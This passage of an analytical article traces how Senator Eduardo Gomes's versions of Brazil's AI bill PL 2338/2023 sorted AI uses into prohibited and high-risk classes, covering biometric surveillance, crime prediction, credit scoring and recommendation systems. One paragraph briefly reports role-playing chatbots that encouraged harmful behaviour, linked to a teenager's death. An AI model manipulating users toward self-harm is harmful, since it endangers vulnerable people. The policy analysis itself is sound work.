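# How Eduardo Gomes's versions of Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023) classified AI systems by risk

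## What is PL 2338/2023, and what did Gomes change in it?

PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill") is a proposed general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. Senator Eduardo Gomes rewrote it several times between April and December 2024, and the Senate passed his last version on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, Brazil's lower house, received it in March 2025 and was still discussing it in October 2026.

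The bill regulates AI by risk, so the duties grow with the harm a use of AI could do. It bans a few uses, which it classes as excessive risk. A longer list of uses counts as high risk. These stay legal, but the people who build or run the systems take on extra duties, and the people affected gain extra rights. A system's classification depends mostly on what it is used for. Software that sorts holiday photographs and software that sorts job applicants may fall under different rules even if they share most of their code. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, works in much the same way, with its own prohibited practices and high-risk list.

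Gomes kept this structure but changed which systems go into each class, who decides a system's class, how heavy the duties are, and which systems the law exempts entirely.

### Where the bill came from

Senator Styvenson Valentim introduced two short AI bills in 2019. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck followed with PL 21/2020, which the Chamber passed and sent to the Senate. The bill had ten articles, mostly foundations, principles and guidelines, and left detailed rules to each sector's regulators.

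Pacheco set up a commission of jurists in 2022 to help senators write a fuller bill. The commission's final report included a draft bill, which Pacheco drew on heavily for PL 2338/2023, according to the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), the committee agenda that carries Gomes's first full report. The European Commission had already proposed its AI Act in 2021.

The original bill had 45 articles in nine chapters. The first chapter covered definitions and principles, and the second covered the rights of people affected by AI systems. The third, on risk, provided for a preliminary assessment to identify a system's risks and set separate rules for excessive-risk and high-risk systems. The two regulated classes, and the idea of assessing a system to place it in one of them, therefore predate Gomes's involvement. The remaining chapters dealt with internal governance, civil liability,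 codes of good practice, the reporting of serious incidents, and supervision, including penalties and a public database of high-risk AI. The law would have taken effect one year after publication.

### Gomes as rapporteur

On 15 August 2023, at Pacheco's request, the Senate created a temporary committee on AI (CTIA, from its Portuguese initials) with thirteen full members. Two days later the members elected Senator Carlos Viana as chair, and he appointed Gomes, a senator for the state of Tocantins from the right-wing Partido Liberal, as rapporteur (*relator*).

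A rapporteur in the Brazilian Congress studies a bill, reports on it, recommends which amendments to accept, in full or in part, and drafts the text that colleagues then vote on. That text can be a substitute (*substitutivo*), which replaces the whole bill, and Gomes wrote one. In his first full report, he considered six amendments, accepting one, accepting three in part and rejecting two, and proposed a whole new text. He also recommended that the Senate drop as moot the nine other AI bills it was then considering together with PL 2338/2023.

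Committee members can check this power. They can demand time to study a report, as Senators Fabiano Contarato and Weverton did in June 2024, file more amendments, ask for separate votes on particular passages, or vote no. A substitute is therefore both a draft and a bargaining position, and Gomes made some concessions and partly withdrew others. Between late November and early December, for instance, he went from fully to partially accepting four amendments from Contarato, Alessandro Vieira and Rogério Carvalho, and took on several newly filed ones.

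The formal dates in the table come from *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the Senado Federal's official log of the bill's passage.

| Version | Date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill | May 2023 | Pacheco's text, based on the jurists' draft |
| April draft | 24 April 2024 | Gomes's preliminary text, ahead of any formal report |
| June report | 7 June 2024 | First full report and substitute; a revised report followed on 18 June, when the CTIA took up the bill |
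| July supplement | 4 July 2024 | Revised report, read in the CTIA after three days of hearings |
| November supplement | 27 November 2024 | Revised report, read the next day, with wider exclusions and a voluntary preliminary assessment |
| December committee text | 5 December 2024 | Substitute approved by the CTIA, after a further supplement on 3 December |
| Senate-approved text | 10 December 2024 | The committee's substitute with a wording change in Article 44 |

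The committee held a hearing on risk classification on July 1. At least five of the seven speakers came from companies or business associations, including the national industry confederation and the Brazilian software companies' association. Digital rights advocates, a press freedom group and a trade union lawyer spoke the next day at a hearing on the bill in general. Gomes read the July supplement two days later.

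On 9 July the CTIA put off considering the bill, and Senator Marcos Rogério, from Gomes's party, filed requests to postpone the debate and the vote. In September the committee held one more hearing, on self-regulation and good practices. The next version came at the end of November.

When Gomes presented it on 28 November, he counted one preliminary text, four reports, 149 amendments, five extensions of the committee's term and more than 2,000 pages of public contributions (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). His count of four reports matches the official log if the revised report of 18 June is included. Senators filed another 49 amendments by 3 December. Gomes issued a supplement that day and another on 5 December. The second added one amendment, by Rogério, to those accepted in full. In the end, Gomes accepted 27 amendments in full and more than 50 in part.

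### What Gomes wanted the bill to do

In the same speech, Gomes said the law should regulate the use of artificial intelligence rather than the technology itself. Rules tied to a technique become outdated as quickly as the technique does, but a rule about deciding who gets a public benefit, for example, still makes sense when the software changes. This is also why the text can rely so heavily on a list of uses to classify AI systems.

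"Use, not technology" is better read as a rule for sorting AI systems than as an exemption for developers, who also have duties under Gomes's texts. Pacheco's title mentioned only the use of AI, but the title of the version that reached the Chamber also covers its development and promotion (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025).

Gomes also invoked the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to regulate, but little is known about its effects, and by the time they are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Gomes argued that a law passed too soon could smother innovation, while one passed too late could allow irreparable harm. The bill therefore sets core rights and protections now and lets regulators adjust the rest. Gomes rejected a single central agency. Each sector's regulators would keep their roles within a national system, the SIA, coordinated by the data protection authority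 (ANPD).

How well this resolves the dilemma depends on the regulators. If they are slow or underfunded, the flexible part of the law will stay as Congress wrote it. Gomes seemed aware of this problem, and told the committee that the ANPD would need investment and perhaps a new administrative structure to handle the work.

The third aim was to set minimum duties that apply at every level of risk. Gomes described the model as one that concentrates on high risk but does not depend exclusively on the level of risk, because a "minimum and uniform" set of instruments guarantees rights and imposes general obligations. Without these minimum duties, a company just outside the high-risk class would have no obligations, while one just inside would face all of them. With them, a mistake in classification matters less, though it still matters because the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems.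 The original bill had leaned the same way, placing its chapter on rights before its chapter on risk.

Most of the changes Gomes announced that day eased the requirements on companies. The preliminary assessment became a recommended practice instead of an obligation. Operating on a large scale stopped being a criterion for high risk. Projects that were in the public interest or served the country's science and technology priorities could qualify for simplified rules. Gomes also deleted the concept of an *encarregado*, a designated person in charge, so that companies could organise their own internal governance. Rogério and Senators Marcos Pontes and Laércio Oliveira had requested this last change in their amendments.

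Gomes also strengthened some protections, adopting part of an amendment by Vieira on protecting children and adolescents and making copyright one of the law's foundations. But on the whole, the November supplement was a concession to those who thought the earlier texts too burdensome. Gomes more or less presented it that way, speaking of a need to protect rights without rigidly constraining technological development.

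Gomes also claimed that Brazil had moved past the question of whether to regulate AI and that there was now a "clear consensus" in favour. This overstated the agreement, though it was broad by December. Brasil de Fato (2024), a left-wing newspaper, reported that the committee approved the bill by a symbolic vote, in which individual votes aren't counted, after a deal between the party blocs. But four senators opposed the text on the floor, according to the Senate's log, including Hamilton Mourão, a former vice-president of Brazil.

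### What the bill leaves out

The law would not apply to some systems, so they would have no risk class. The November supplement widened this group.

One exclusion covers individuals who use AI for purely private, non-economic purposes. For example, someone who uses an image generator to make birthday cards has no duties under the bill. The exclusion applies only to that person's use, so the company that sells the image generator cannot rely on it. The criminal code and other laws still apply to private misconduct.

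The bill also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but it still covers testing in real conditions. Gomes adopted the exclusion partly from amendments by Rogério and Oliveira, and said its purpose was to encourage innovation. The distinction is sensible for a bill about use, since a model in a laboratory isn't being used to make decisions about anyone. A hospital that tries out a diagnostic system on patients exposes them to its errors, even if the system isn't on sale yet.

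However, this exclusion means the bill doesn't cover dangers that arise during development, before release and outside a real-world trial. Gomes intended the exclusion to let firms experiment without "excessive" regulatory burden.

The bill also excludes systems used only for national defence. Legislators left these to other rules, as the European Union did when it kept military systems out of the AI Act. The reasoning about exposure does not apply to this exclusion, since military systems can do grave harm.

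### From the Senate to the Chamber

The CTIA approved the substitute on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate took it up five days later with Gomes again as rapporteur. Senators had filed 45 more amendments by then. Their author withdrew 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The Senate rejected those 31, adopted the substitute, and archived the seven remaining AI bills.

On 17 March 2025 the Senate sent the bill to the Chamber for review under Article 65 of the Constitution. If the Chamber approves it unchanged, it goes to the president for signature. If the Chamber amends it, it returns to the Senate, which decides on the changes. Gomes told the CTIA in November 2024 that the bill would probably go to the Chamber and come back.

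Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, created a special committee for the bill and picked the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur. Luísa Canziani was to chair the committee, according to the political news site Congresso em Foco. The committee held twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

A vote seemed close in June 2026, but Motta ruled it out for that week. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* noted that Ribeiro's report was still in preparation and that Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, also reported that progress depended on talks between the two houses. Article 65 lets senators strike out whatever the deputies change,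 so Motta's condition makes sense, and Gomes's text remains the starting point for any deal.

In late August, during the election campaign, Ribeiro was still the rapporteur, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October, the Senate news service's *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026) described the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. On 5 November, after the election, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still discussed the bill's stage in the Chamber and whether AI developers would have to pay rights holders.

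## Which uses of AI did Gomes's texts prohibit?

Article 13 of the June report would ban seven uses of AI, which make up the excessive-risk class. The original bill banned only three uses and put strict conditions on a fourth, live biometric identification by the police. Gomes added most of the other bans in April 2024, and later versions changed what several of the bans cover.

The April wording in the table is the version that Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), a network of more than 50 civil society organisations, quoted in comments it and five allied groups sent Gomes that May.

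| Use of AI | Original bill | April draft | June report | Senate-approved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Ban on subliminal techniques | Ban on subliminal techniques | Ban on subliminal techniques | Ban on any technique, if manipulation is the system's purpose |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Ban, for specific groups | Ban, for anyone | Ban, for anyone | Ban, if this is the system's purpose |
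| Social scoring by public authorities | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Child sexual abuse material | No ban | Ban | Ban | Ban, if this is the system's purpose |
| Predicting crime from traits or past behaviour | High risk | Ban | Ban | Ban, if this is the system's purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | No ban | Ban on some | Ban on all | Ban on all |
| Live remote biometric identification in public | Police use only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation | Ban with four exceptions | Ban with four exceptions | Ban with four exceptions |

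### Manipulation and social scoring

The June report's ban on manipulation covers only systems that use subliminal techniques, which normally means influencing people without their noticing. The techniques must aim to steer the behaviour of a person or group, or have that effect, and the behaviour must harm or be likely to harm someone's health, safety or other fundamental rights. The ban could cover an app that flashed images too briefly to notice, to keep people gambling. It would not cover a pushy advert in plain sight, because the advert isn't subliminal.

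The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has the same tests of effect and harm, but it also covers techniques that are not hidden. The original bill protected specific groups, such as people of a certain age or with a disability. Gomes extended the ban to any vulnerability of any person, so it could cover a system that picks out people in debt and steers them towards ruinous loans.

At the hearing of 1 July 2024, the lawyer Patricia Peck objected in *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA* that this wording was too open for a prohibition. A company can't easily tell in advance whether its product is "likely" to harm some fundamental right. The Senate-approved text omits the words about likely harm and covers only behaviour that causes harm.

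The December committee text also dropped the word "subliminal", which had been in the June report. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) summarised the December text in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. As an example of what the text forbids, they gave chatbots that play a character and encourage harmful behaviour, and cited the death of a 14-year-old in the United States after compulsive use of one. Such a chatbot influences its users openly rather than subliminally, so the June wording would probably not have covered it.

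The ban on social scoring is narrow, and it barely changed between the original bill and the Senate's vote. It applies only when public authorities rate people on their social behaviour or personality, using a "universal" score that affects access to goods, services or public policies. The scoring must also be illegitimate or disproportionate. The ban does not cover a private company's customer score, and it probably does not cover a welfare agency's fraud score, because that score serves only one programme. A government that built a universal score could still argue that its aims were legitimate and its methods proportionate.

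### Abuse material and the purpose test

The June report bans systems that enable people to produce or spread material depicting the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, or that make such material easier to create. Read literally, this could outlaw almost any capable image generator, since a determined user might be able to produce such material with it.

The Senate-approved text bans such systems only if they were made or used "with the purpose of" enabling this. The same phrase limits the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities and predicting crime. In August 2025, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a paper for the Chamber's AI committee, called for removing the phrase. The coalition argued that intent is subjective and hard to prove, and that the phrase allows a tool that generates abuse material as long as nobody designed it for that. It also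 argued that the phrase weakens the incentive to build in safeguards.

The coalition is right about the gap, but its wording would bring back the June report's problem with general-purpose tools. A separate paragraph of the Senate-approved text partly addresses the gap by requiring developers to take measures against the use of their systems for any of the prohibited purposes. The maker of an ordinary image generator would therefore have to block abuse material, but the generator would remain legal. How much this protects children depends on which measures regulators accept as adequate, which Article 13 does not specify.

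The coalition's rewrite would also restore the words "subliminal techniques" to the ban on manipulation. That would narrow the ban again, so it might no longer cover the character chatbot.

In May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked Gomes to add development and distribution to the prohibited acts, which were then "implementation and use", because otherwise a company could legally build and circulate a system that nobody in Brazil could legally use. Gomes's June report kept the old wording. By the time the committee voted on 5 December, the text also prohibited development, but not distribution.

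The addition has a limited effect because the bill still excludes pre-market research and development. The ban would probably not cover a laboratory that builds a crime-prediction system and never releases it. The added word matters more for a company that builds a prohibited system and sells it for others to run.

Regulators may have less power over the list of prohibited uses than the original bill gave them. That bill let the competent authority add to both the prohibited and the high-risk uses. Gomes rejected Carlos Viana's amendment to remove this power, arguing that technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. But in the Senado Federal's published version of his June text, the articles on updating the classification mention only high-risk systems.

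### Predicting crime

The June report bans systems that use people's personality, characteristics or past behaviour, "criminal or not", to assess how likely they are to commit a crime or other offence, or to reoffend. The ban covers assessments of groups as well as individuals, whoever runs the system and even if a human makes the final decision. For example, a program that scored prisoners' risk of reoffending for a parole hearing would be illegal. The original bill instead classified such assessments as high-risk when the authorities made them.

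However, two items on the June report's high-risk list closely resemble the banned use. Item IX covers police analysis of large datasets to find patterns and "behavioural profiles". Item X covers administrative authorities' use of AI in investigations to judge the credibility of evidence and to predict offences by profiling individuals. Both items were still on the list when the Senate voted.

Item IX can coexist with the ban. Police could use software to link burglaries committed in the same way, or to find the streets where burglaries cluster, without rating anyone's likelihood of offending. But if they took the profile of a typical burglar and looked for residents who matched it, they would be judging people's risk from their characteristics, which Article 13 forbids.

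Item X is much harder to reconcile with Article 13. Suppose a tax agency scores taxpayers on their past returns to predict who will evade tax. Article 13 appears to ban this, because the agency is assessing past behaviour to estimate the risk of an offence. But item X classifies it as high risk, because an administrative authority is predicting offences from individual profiles. The kind of data used doesn't separate the two rules, because "characteristics" and "past behaviour" cover nearly everything an agency could put into a profile.

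The ban should probably take precedence over the high-risk listing, because listing a use as high-risk adds duties to it but does not authorise it. Item X would then apply mainly to checking evidence. But the agency's lawyers could argue that Congress would be unlikely to write rules for a practice it had just banned, and a court might agree.

The conflict looks like a leftover from redrafting. In the original bill, crime-risk assessment and the text of item X were both on the high-risk list and did not conflict. Gomes's April draft replaced that list with criteria for regulators to apply. When Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked him to restore part of the original list, it left out predictive policing because that belonged among the prohibitions. In June, Gomes restored a list that included items IX and X.

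In 2025, Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked the Chamber to move prediction by profiling from item X to Article 13. It argued that such systems reinforce racism, citing research by the news organisation ProPublica on COMPAS, a program used in the United States to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Since Article 13 already bans crime prediction, deleting the second half of item X might be enough. For item IX, the coalition wanted police to anonymise the data beforehand where possible.

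### Autonomous weapons

Gomes's texts define autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The April draft banned them if they did not allow meaningful human control, if their effects were unpredictable or indiscriminate, or if their use would violate international humanitarian law. For control to be meaningful, operators had to be able to limit where and for how long the weapon worked, approve the context of its use, stop it from changing its mission without human approval, and supervise it constantly so that they could shut it down.

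Coalizão Direitos na Rede objected to regulating these weapons instead of banning them. It argued that nobody should let machines make life-and-death decisions, and that the draft could allow Brazilian police to use the weapons within the country. It also pointed out that the draft was inconsistent, because it set detailed conditions for weapons but excluded national defence from the law.

The June report dropped the conditions and banned autonomous weapons altogether. In the revised report of 18 June, which is in the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024), Gomes called this a total prohibition "without any kind of flexibility".

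The weapons ban has no exceptions within the law's scope, but the law excludes systems developed and used solely for national defence. The armed forces, the most likely buyers of such weapons, could therefore still acquire them. The ban does cover the police and private security firms. It could also cover a weapon that the army shares with the police, since that weapon would no longer be solely for defence. This addresses the coalition's worry about domestic use but not its point about the defence exclusion.

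### Live biometric identification

The last prohibition applies to systems that identify people at a distance, in real time and in places open to the public. A system must meet all three conditions, so the prohibition doesn't cover unlocking a phone with one's face or running recorded footage through face recognition the next day.

The original bill's rule covered only public security. Gomes turned it into a general ban, with four exceptions for law enforcement and rescue:

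- **Criminal investigations and prosecutions.** A judge must authorise the use beforehand and give reasons. There must be reasonable signs that someone took part in an offence, no other available way to get the evidence, and an offence that is more than minor.
- **Victims, missing people and emergencies.** Police may search for victims of crime and missing people, or act on a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. This exception does not mention a judge.
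- **People caught in the act.** The crime must carry a maximum prison sentence of more than two years, and the police must inform a judge immediately.
- **Fugitives and court orders.** Police may look for escaped defendants, carry out arrest warrants and enforce restrictive measures that a court has ordered.

Every use must also be proportionate and strictly necessary to the public interest. It must respect due process and judicial control, and guard against discrimination. The responsible official must review the algorithm's match. The original bill required that review before anyone took action against the person identified, but Gomes's texts do not specify when it must happen.

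The version that Peck quoted on 1 July added a reference to Brazil's data protection law and dropped the word "maximum" from the exception for people caught in the act. The Senate-approved text kept both changes. Without that word, a crime "punished" with more than two years in prison could mean one whose longest sentence exceeds two years or one whose shortest sentence does. The second reading would cover far fewer crimes.

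Suppose a city wants to use live face recognition at a street festival to find people with outstanding arrest warrants. The ban covers this use because the cameras identify people at a distance, in real time and in public, but the exception for arrest warrants allows it. A judge has already ordered each arrest, and the city needs no further authorisation to scan the crowd. The exception doesn't require a serious offence, so the list could include people wanted over unpaid child support, for which Brazilian courts can order imprisonment. If the police added suspects without warrants, they would need a judge's permission under the first exception.

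Suppose 200,000 people attend an event and 50 of them are wanted. The system recognises 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It produces 45 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so roughly four out of five people it flags are not wanted. An official who checks each match before officers act could catch many of these errors before they lead to an arrest, while a later check could only correct them.

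The city would also have to show that scanning everyone was proportionate and strictly necessary, and carry out the impact assessment that the bill requires for public biometric systems. But Article 13 sets no limit on how long the operation may last, how large an area it may cover or how long the city may keep the scans.

### The dispute over the exceptions

Before Gomes rewrote the bill, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) welcomed the original in a technical note for the coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, but thought facial recognition and public security needed more debate. After the April draft, the consumer institute Idec (2024) called its exceptions a "critical point", and the coalition asked Gomes to delete all of them.

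The coalition complained mainly that the draft removed the few guarantees the original had offered. Under the original bill, police could use live identification only if Congress passed a specific federal law allowing it, and only with a judge's authorisation in an individual criminal case. Gomes dropped the requirement of a separate law, so the exceptions would apply as soon as the bill took effect. He also added the exception for fugitives and warrants. These changes made possible, under the general AI law, a festival operation that the original would have blocked until Congress passed a further law.

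The coalition also described police violently stopping a mother and son in Bahia after a false match, and escorting a football fan out of a packed stadium in Sergipe, where the authorities later shut the system down. It cited research showing more errors for Black people, especially Black women, and an estimate by Panóptico, a project that monitors facial recognition, that the money spent on Bahia's system could have bought 1,500 ambulances.

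Some of this evidence is indirect. In the best-known study that the coalition and its allies cite, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) tested how well commercial programs guessed a person's gender, not how well they matched a face to a watchlist. The wrongful stops are more direct evidence, but a handful of cases can't show how often they happen.

Better software and careful checking could reduce these errors. But the coalition also argues that live identification scans everyone who walks past, whether or not they are on a list, and discourages people from speaking and gathering freely. This objection would apply even to a system that made no mistakes. Whether to allow any exceptions therefore depends mostly on whether finding a few people justifies scanning everyone.

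Gomes did not defend the exceptions one by one in the June report. He came closest when replying to another amendment by Viana, on which biometric systems should count as high risk. He wrote that mass use had shown that biometric identification does not generally have the potential to cause significant harm. This is a weak argument for police cameras. Much of the everyday use of biometrics is checking one face or fingerprint against one record, for instance to open a banking app. A mistake there usually means trying again, while a mistake at the festival could lead to an arrest.

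The exceptions have a stronger justification than the one Gomes gave. A network of cameras may find a missing child, or a violent fugitive whose arrest a judge has already ordered, much sooner than officers carrying photographs. This argument is strongest for urgent searches, though, and the exception for warrants doesn't require urgency.

Senator Fabiano Contarato filed an amendment to tighten the biometric rules, and Gomes accepted it in part from 18 June onwards, according to the Senado Federal's log. He kept the four exceptions. Before the final Senate vote, coalition member André Fernandes was still describing police use of the technology as especially dangerous, Brasil de Fato reported. Data Privacy Brasil opposed remote facial recognition throughout 2024, but Zanatta and Rielli, writing for the organisation, still urged the Senate to pass the bill.

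Coalizão Direitos na Rede raised the matter with the Chamber again in 2025, arguing that the exceptions made the ban meaningless by legalising much of what Brazilian police were already doing. It said the exceptions also left those uses in a "regulatory limbo", because the bill did not say what level of risk they carried or which governance rules applied. This second criticism is partly right, because police face recognition under an exception is neither prohibited nor named on the high-risk list. However, the safeguards in Article 13 and the duty to assess its impact still apply.

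The coalition also wanted to ban emotion recognition in public and semi-open places, which the Senate had left as high risk. It argued that facial features do not reliably reveal what people feel, and compared the practice to the work of Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century criminologist who claimed to recognise criminals by their physical features. Its draft would allow emotion recognition only for therapy, with informed consent and direct human supervision.

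The coalition's rewrite would remove all four exceptions to the ban on live identification but limit the ban to "public security purposes". This would settle a question Peck raised at the 2024 hearing, though perhaps not as the coalition intended. She asked what the ban meant for shops, bank branches, schools and football stadiums, since the exceptions covered only policing and the courts. Under the Senate-approved text, a shop that scans customers' faces at the door to spot known shoplifters seems to break the law. Under the coalition's version, the police could not use live face recognition at the festival, but the shop could argue that its cameras were for private security and keep using them.

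## Which uses counted as high-risk, and why did the list change?

The original bill listed its high-risk uses in Article 17. Gomes's April draft replaced the list with criteria for regulators to apply. Until they did, a hospital with diagnostic software, for example, could not have known whether the heavier duties applied to it. In May, Idec complained to Gomes that the draft put off the classification without saying which authority would do it.

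In June, Gomes brought back a list of high-risk uses, in Article 14, and kept criteria for adding to it. The list had 13 items then and 12 when the committee voted in December.

Gomes wanted the rules to cover AI systems that can have serious effects on individuals or on public debate, according to the June report published by the Senado Federal. His examples were student admissions, access to public benefits and content recommendation on large platforms. He wrote that trivial AI, such as spelling checkers, spam filters and computer opponents in games, needs no specific rules.

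### The June list

| Field | High-risk uses | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity | Relevant risk to people's physical integrity and of interrupting essential services |
| Vehicles | Autonomous vehicles in public spaces | Relevant risk to people's physical integrity |
| Health | Helping with diagnoses and medical procedures | Relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity |
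| Education | Deciding who gets into a school or course; assessing and monitoring students | None |
| Work | Hiring, promoting and dismissing people, allocating tasks, monitoring performance and behaviour | None |
| Essential services | Deciding who gets, keeps or loses essential public or private services; setting priorities for emergency calls | None |
| Courts | Helping judges investigate facts and apply the law | Risk to individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law; administrative tasks don't count |
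| Policing, investigations and borders | Searching large datasets for crime patterns; judging evidence and predicting offences in administrative investigations; assessing who may enter Brazil | None |
| Biometrics | Recognising emotions | Systems that only confirm a person's identity don't count |
| Online content | Producing, curating, recommending and distributing content | Large scale, significant automation, and the aim of maximising time spent and engagement |

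In his revised report of 18 June, also published by the Senado Federal, Gomes said he had revised almost every item so that the list would not put whole sectors in the high-risk class. For example, the list includes diagnostic aids only if they pose a "relevant" risk. In the same report, Gomes gave medical diagnosis as an example of AI whose risks people already control well enough, usually through human supervision.

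The June text does not define "relevant". Read literally, its health item requires a risk to both physical and mental integrity, so a program that helps diagnose anxiety could avoid the high-risk label if its mistakes harmed only patients' mental health. A court would probably read "and" as "or", but a company could argue for the literal reading.

### Biometric identification

The original high-risk list included biometric identification systems. Senator Carlos Viana proposed an amendment to keep them on the list only when public authorities used them for criminal investigation and public security. Gomes accepted it in part, saying that mass use had been mostly harmless, and of these systems kept only emotion recognition on the list.

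Gomes therefore removed even the police uses that Viana would have left on the list. Article 13 restricts live identification in public, but his version neither bans police searches of recorded footage nor lists them as high-risk.

Like Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), a multisector body, objected that the high-risk list does not name the police uses allowed under the ban's exceptions. Its 2026 note on the bill cited the monitoring project O Panóptico, which counted 495 active facial recognition projects in Brazilian public security in December 2025.

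### Platform recommendation systems

Gomes wrote that he listed recommendation systems as high-risk in June because they could bias debates, including political ones, and create closed groups in which people keep encountering the same ideas. On 18 June he rejected an amendment by Senator Vanderlan Cardoso that would have added specific measures against biased recommendation systems, but recommendation systems stayed on the list.

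The item was still on the high-risk list in July. *100 IA*, a study by the Rio de Janeiro technology research institute ITS Rio, notes that the July supplement made no change to the list that affected its analysis. The item was gone by the time the committee voted on 5 December.

It is less clear who asked for the removal and what they gave in return. When Gomes went through his main changes on 28 November, in a speech recorded in the Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he said that the high-risk classification would now take account of freedom of expression, but he did not mention dropping the platforms. The removal may well have been part of the party blocs' deal before the committee vote.

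The Senate-approved text also makes it harder for regulators to put such systems back on the high-risk list. According to CGI.br, Article 77 requires a specific law to regulate AI systems that can affect freedom of expression, such as those that moderate online content. Recommendation systems probably fall under the same rule, since the order of a feed affects who gets heard.

CGI.br wants the Chamber to delete Article 77 and let regulators consider these systems, in coordination with Brazil's existing internet law and any future law on platforms. It argues that a bill founded partly on freedom of expression should not stop regulators from acting on systems that harm that freedom.

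The June item applied the high-risk duties to systems designed to keep people engaged, whatever content they showed. A general AI law could impose those duties without deciding which posts are acceptable. There is a reasonable case for a separate law on which posts a platform must remove or promote, because such rules come close to regulating speech and Congress may not want to leave them to an agency.

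### Credit scoring

The original bill named credit scoring as high-risk. Viana's amendment would have removed it, but Gomes rejected the amendment. He wrote in the June report that assessing people's capacity to take on debt "undeniably" has relevant consequences for them, so it must remain high-risk. However, Article 14 of the text attached to that report does not mention credit scoring.

Senator Alessandro Vieira then proposed naming credit assessment in the list, with an exception for fraud detection. Gomes rejected the amendment in a report on 18 June without giving a reason. In the same report, he repeated that credit assessment must remain high-risk.

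Perhaps Gomes thought the item on essential services already covered credit, since that item includes "private" services. The EU's AI Act gives this reading some support, because it lists credit scoring under a heading on essential private and public services. But Gomes's text, unlike the Act, doesn't name credit scoring explicitly, so readers have to infer that it is covered.

Lenders and credit bureaus could dispute the inference. The June text does not define "essential", so even if a mortgage counts, a store card may not. A credit bureau could argue that it does not assess access to a service, because it scores people before they apply for anything. Both sides could quote Gomes, who said that credit must stay on the list and then refused to put it there. As the text stands, neither a bank nor a customer who wants to challenge a score can be sure that the bank's scoring system is high-risk.

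Idec had already objected in May to the April draft, whose criteria did not mention credit either. It argued that scoring systems are opaque and often discriminatory. Its most specific evidence concerned Serasa Experian, one of Brazil's main credit bureaus, whose algorithms used the first three digits of a postcode. Those digits had an 83% correlation with where non-white people lived, which suggests that a postcode can stand in for race. The correlation does not show how much the postcode changes anyone's score, which outsiders can't easily find out while the systems remain opaque.

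Idec asked Gomes to add "credit scoring systems" to the criteria. Because the criteria describe kinds of harm and credit scoring is a use, it would have fit better on the June list.

CGI.br returned to the issue in 2026. It wrote that bureaus such as Serasa and SPC Brasil score the whole population, and that the scores affect purchases on credit, mortgages, insurance and sometimes hiring. It cited a Serasa model that sorted people into groups with names such as "undisciplined consumers" and "excluded from the system". The committee proposed a new item for credit analyses, scores and rankings in which AI has a determining role. This would cover both the bureau's score and the bank's decision, so neither of the lender's arguments would work.

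CGI.br also suggested a small correction to the item on essential services. The item is meant to cover systems that assess whether people may receive public services, but readers could take it to mean systems that assess whether people may provide them.

### How much must the system decide?

Some senators thought the whole list was too broad. Izalci Lucas proposed deleting Article 14, or at least its item on critical infrastructure, and argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology in general. Gomes rejected both proposals. He also rejected Senator Efraim Filho's proposal to define regulated systems by a threshold of computing power, because a law tied to a technical specification becomes obsolete.

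Cardoso, in *Emenda aditiva ao art.14, do substitutivo ao Projeto de Lei nº 2338*, proposed a narrower change. He argued that classifying all AI in health or education as high-risk would discourage useful, low-risk products. He compared this to regulating every blade in a hospital as strictly as a scalpel, which would be costly and is unnecessary for scissors that cut labels.

The scissors comparison fits education better than health. In health, the June list covers only diagnostic and procedural aids that pose a relevant risk, so it already excludes low-risk hospital tools. The education item has no such condition, so an app that marks spelling quizzes could count as high-risk because it "assesses students", even though a mistake would lower a child's score by only one mark.

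Cardoso wanted Article 14 to take account of the probability and severity of harm. Gomes accepted his amendment in part, and the Senate-approved text includes those words, followed by a reference to future regulation. They help the maker of the quiz app, who can say that serious harm is unlikely. They also give the maker of a hiring system an argument that was not available under the June list.

Cardoso also wanted to exempt any application that did not "exclusively" determine the outcome. Gomes's June text had a much narrower exemption, for intermediate technologies that neither influence nor determine a result. Suppose a program ranks 500 job applicants and a manager interviews the top ten. The ranking influences who gets the job, so the program would not qualify for the June exemption. It would qualify for Cardoso's because the manager makes the final choice, and almost any other system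 whose output a person has to approve would qualify for the same reason.

The version of Article 14 in CGI.br's note keeps the threshold of influence and adds an exemption for narrow procedural tasks. But for some fields the later wording requires the system to be decisive for the outcome, which moves partway towards Cardoso's position. In the hiring example, the ranking is plainly decisive for the 490 people who never get an interview, but it is harder to say whether it is decisive for the other ten.

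### How much Brazilian AI would the list cover?

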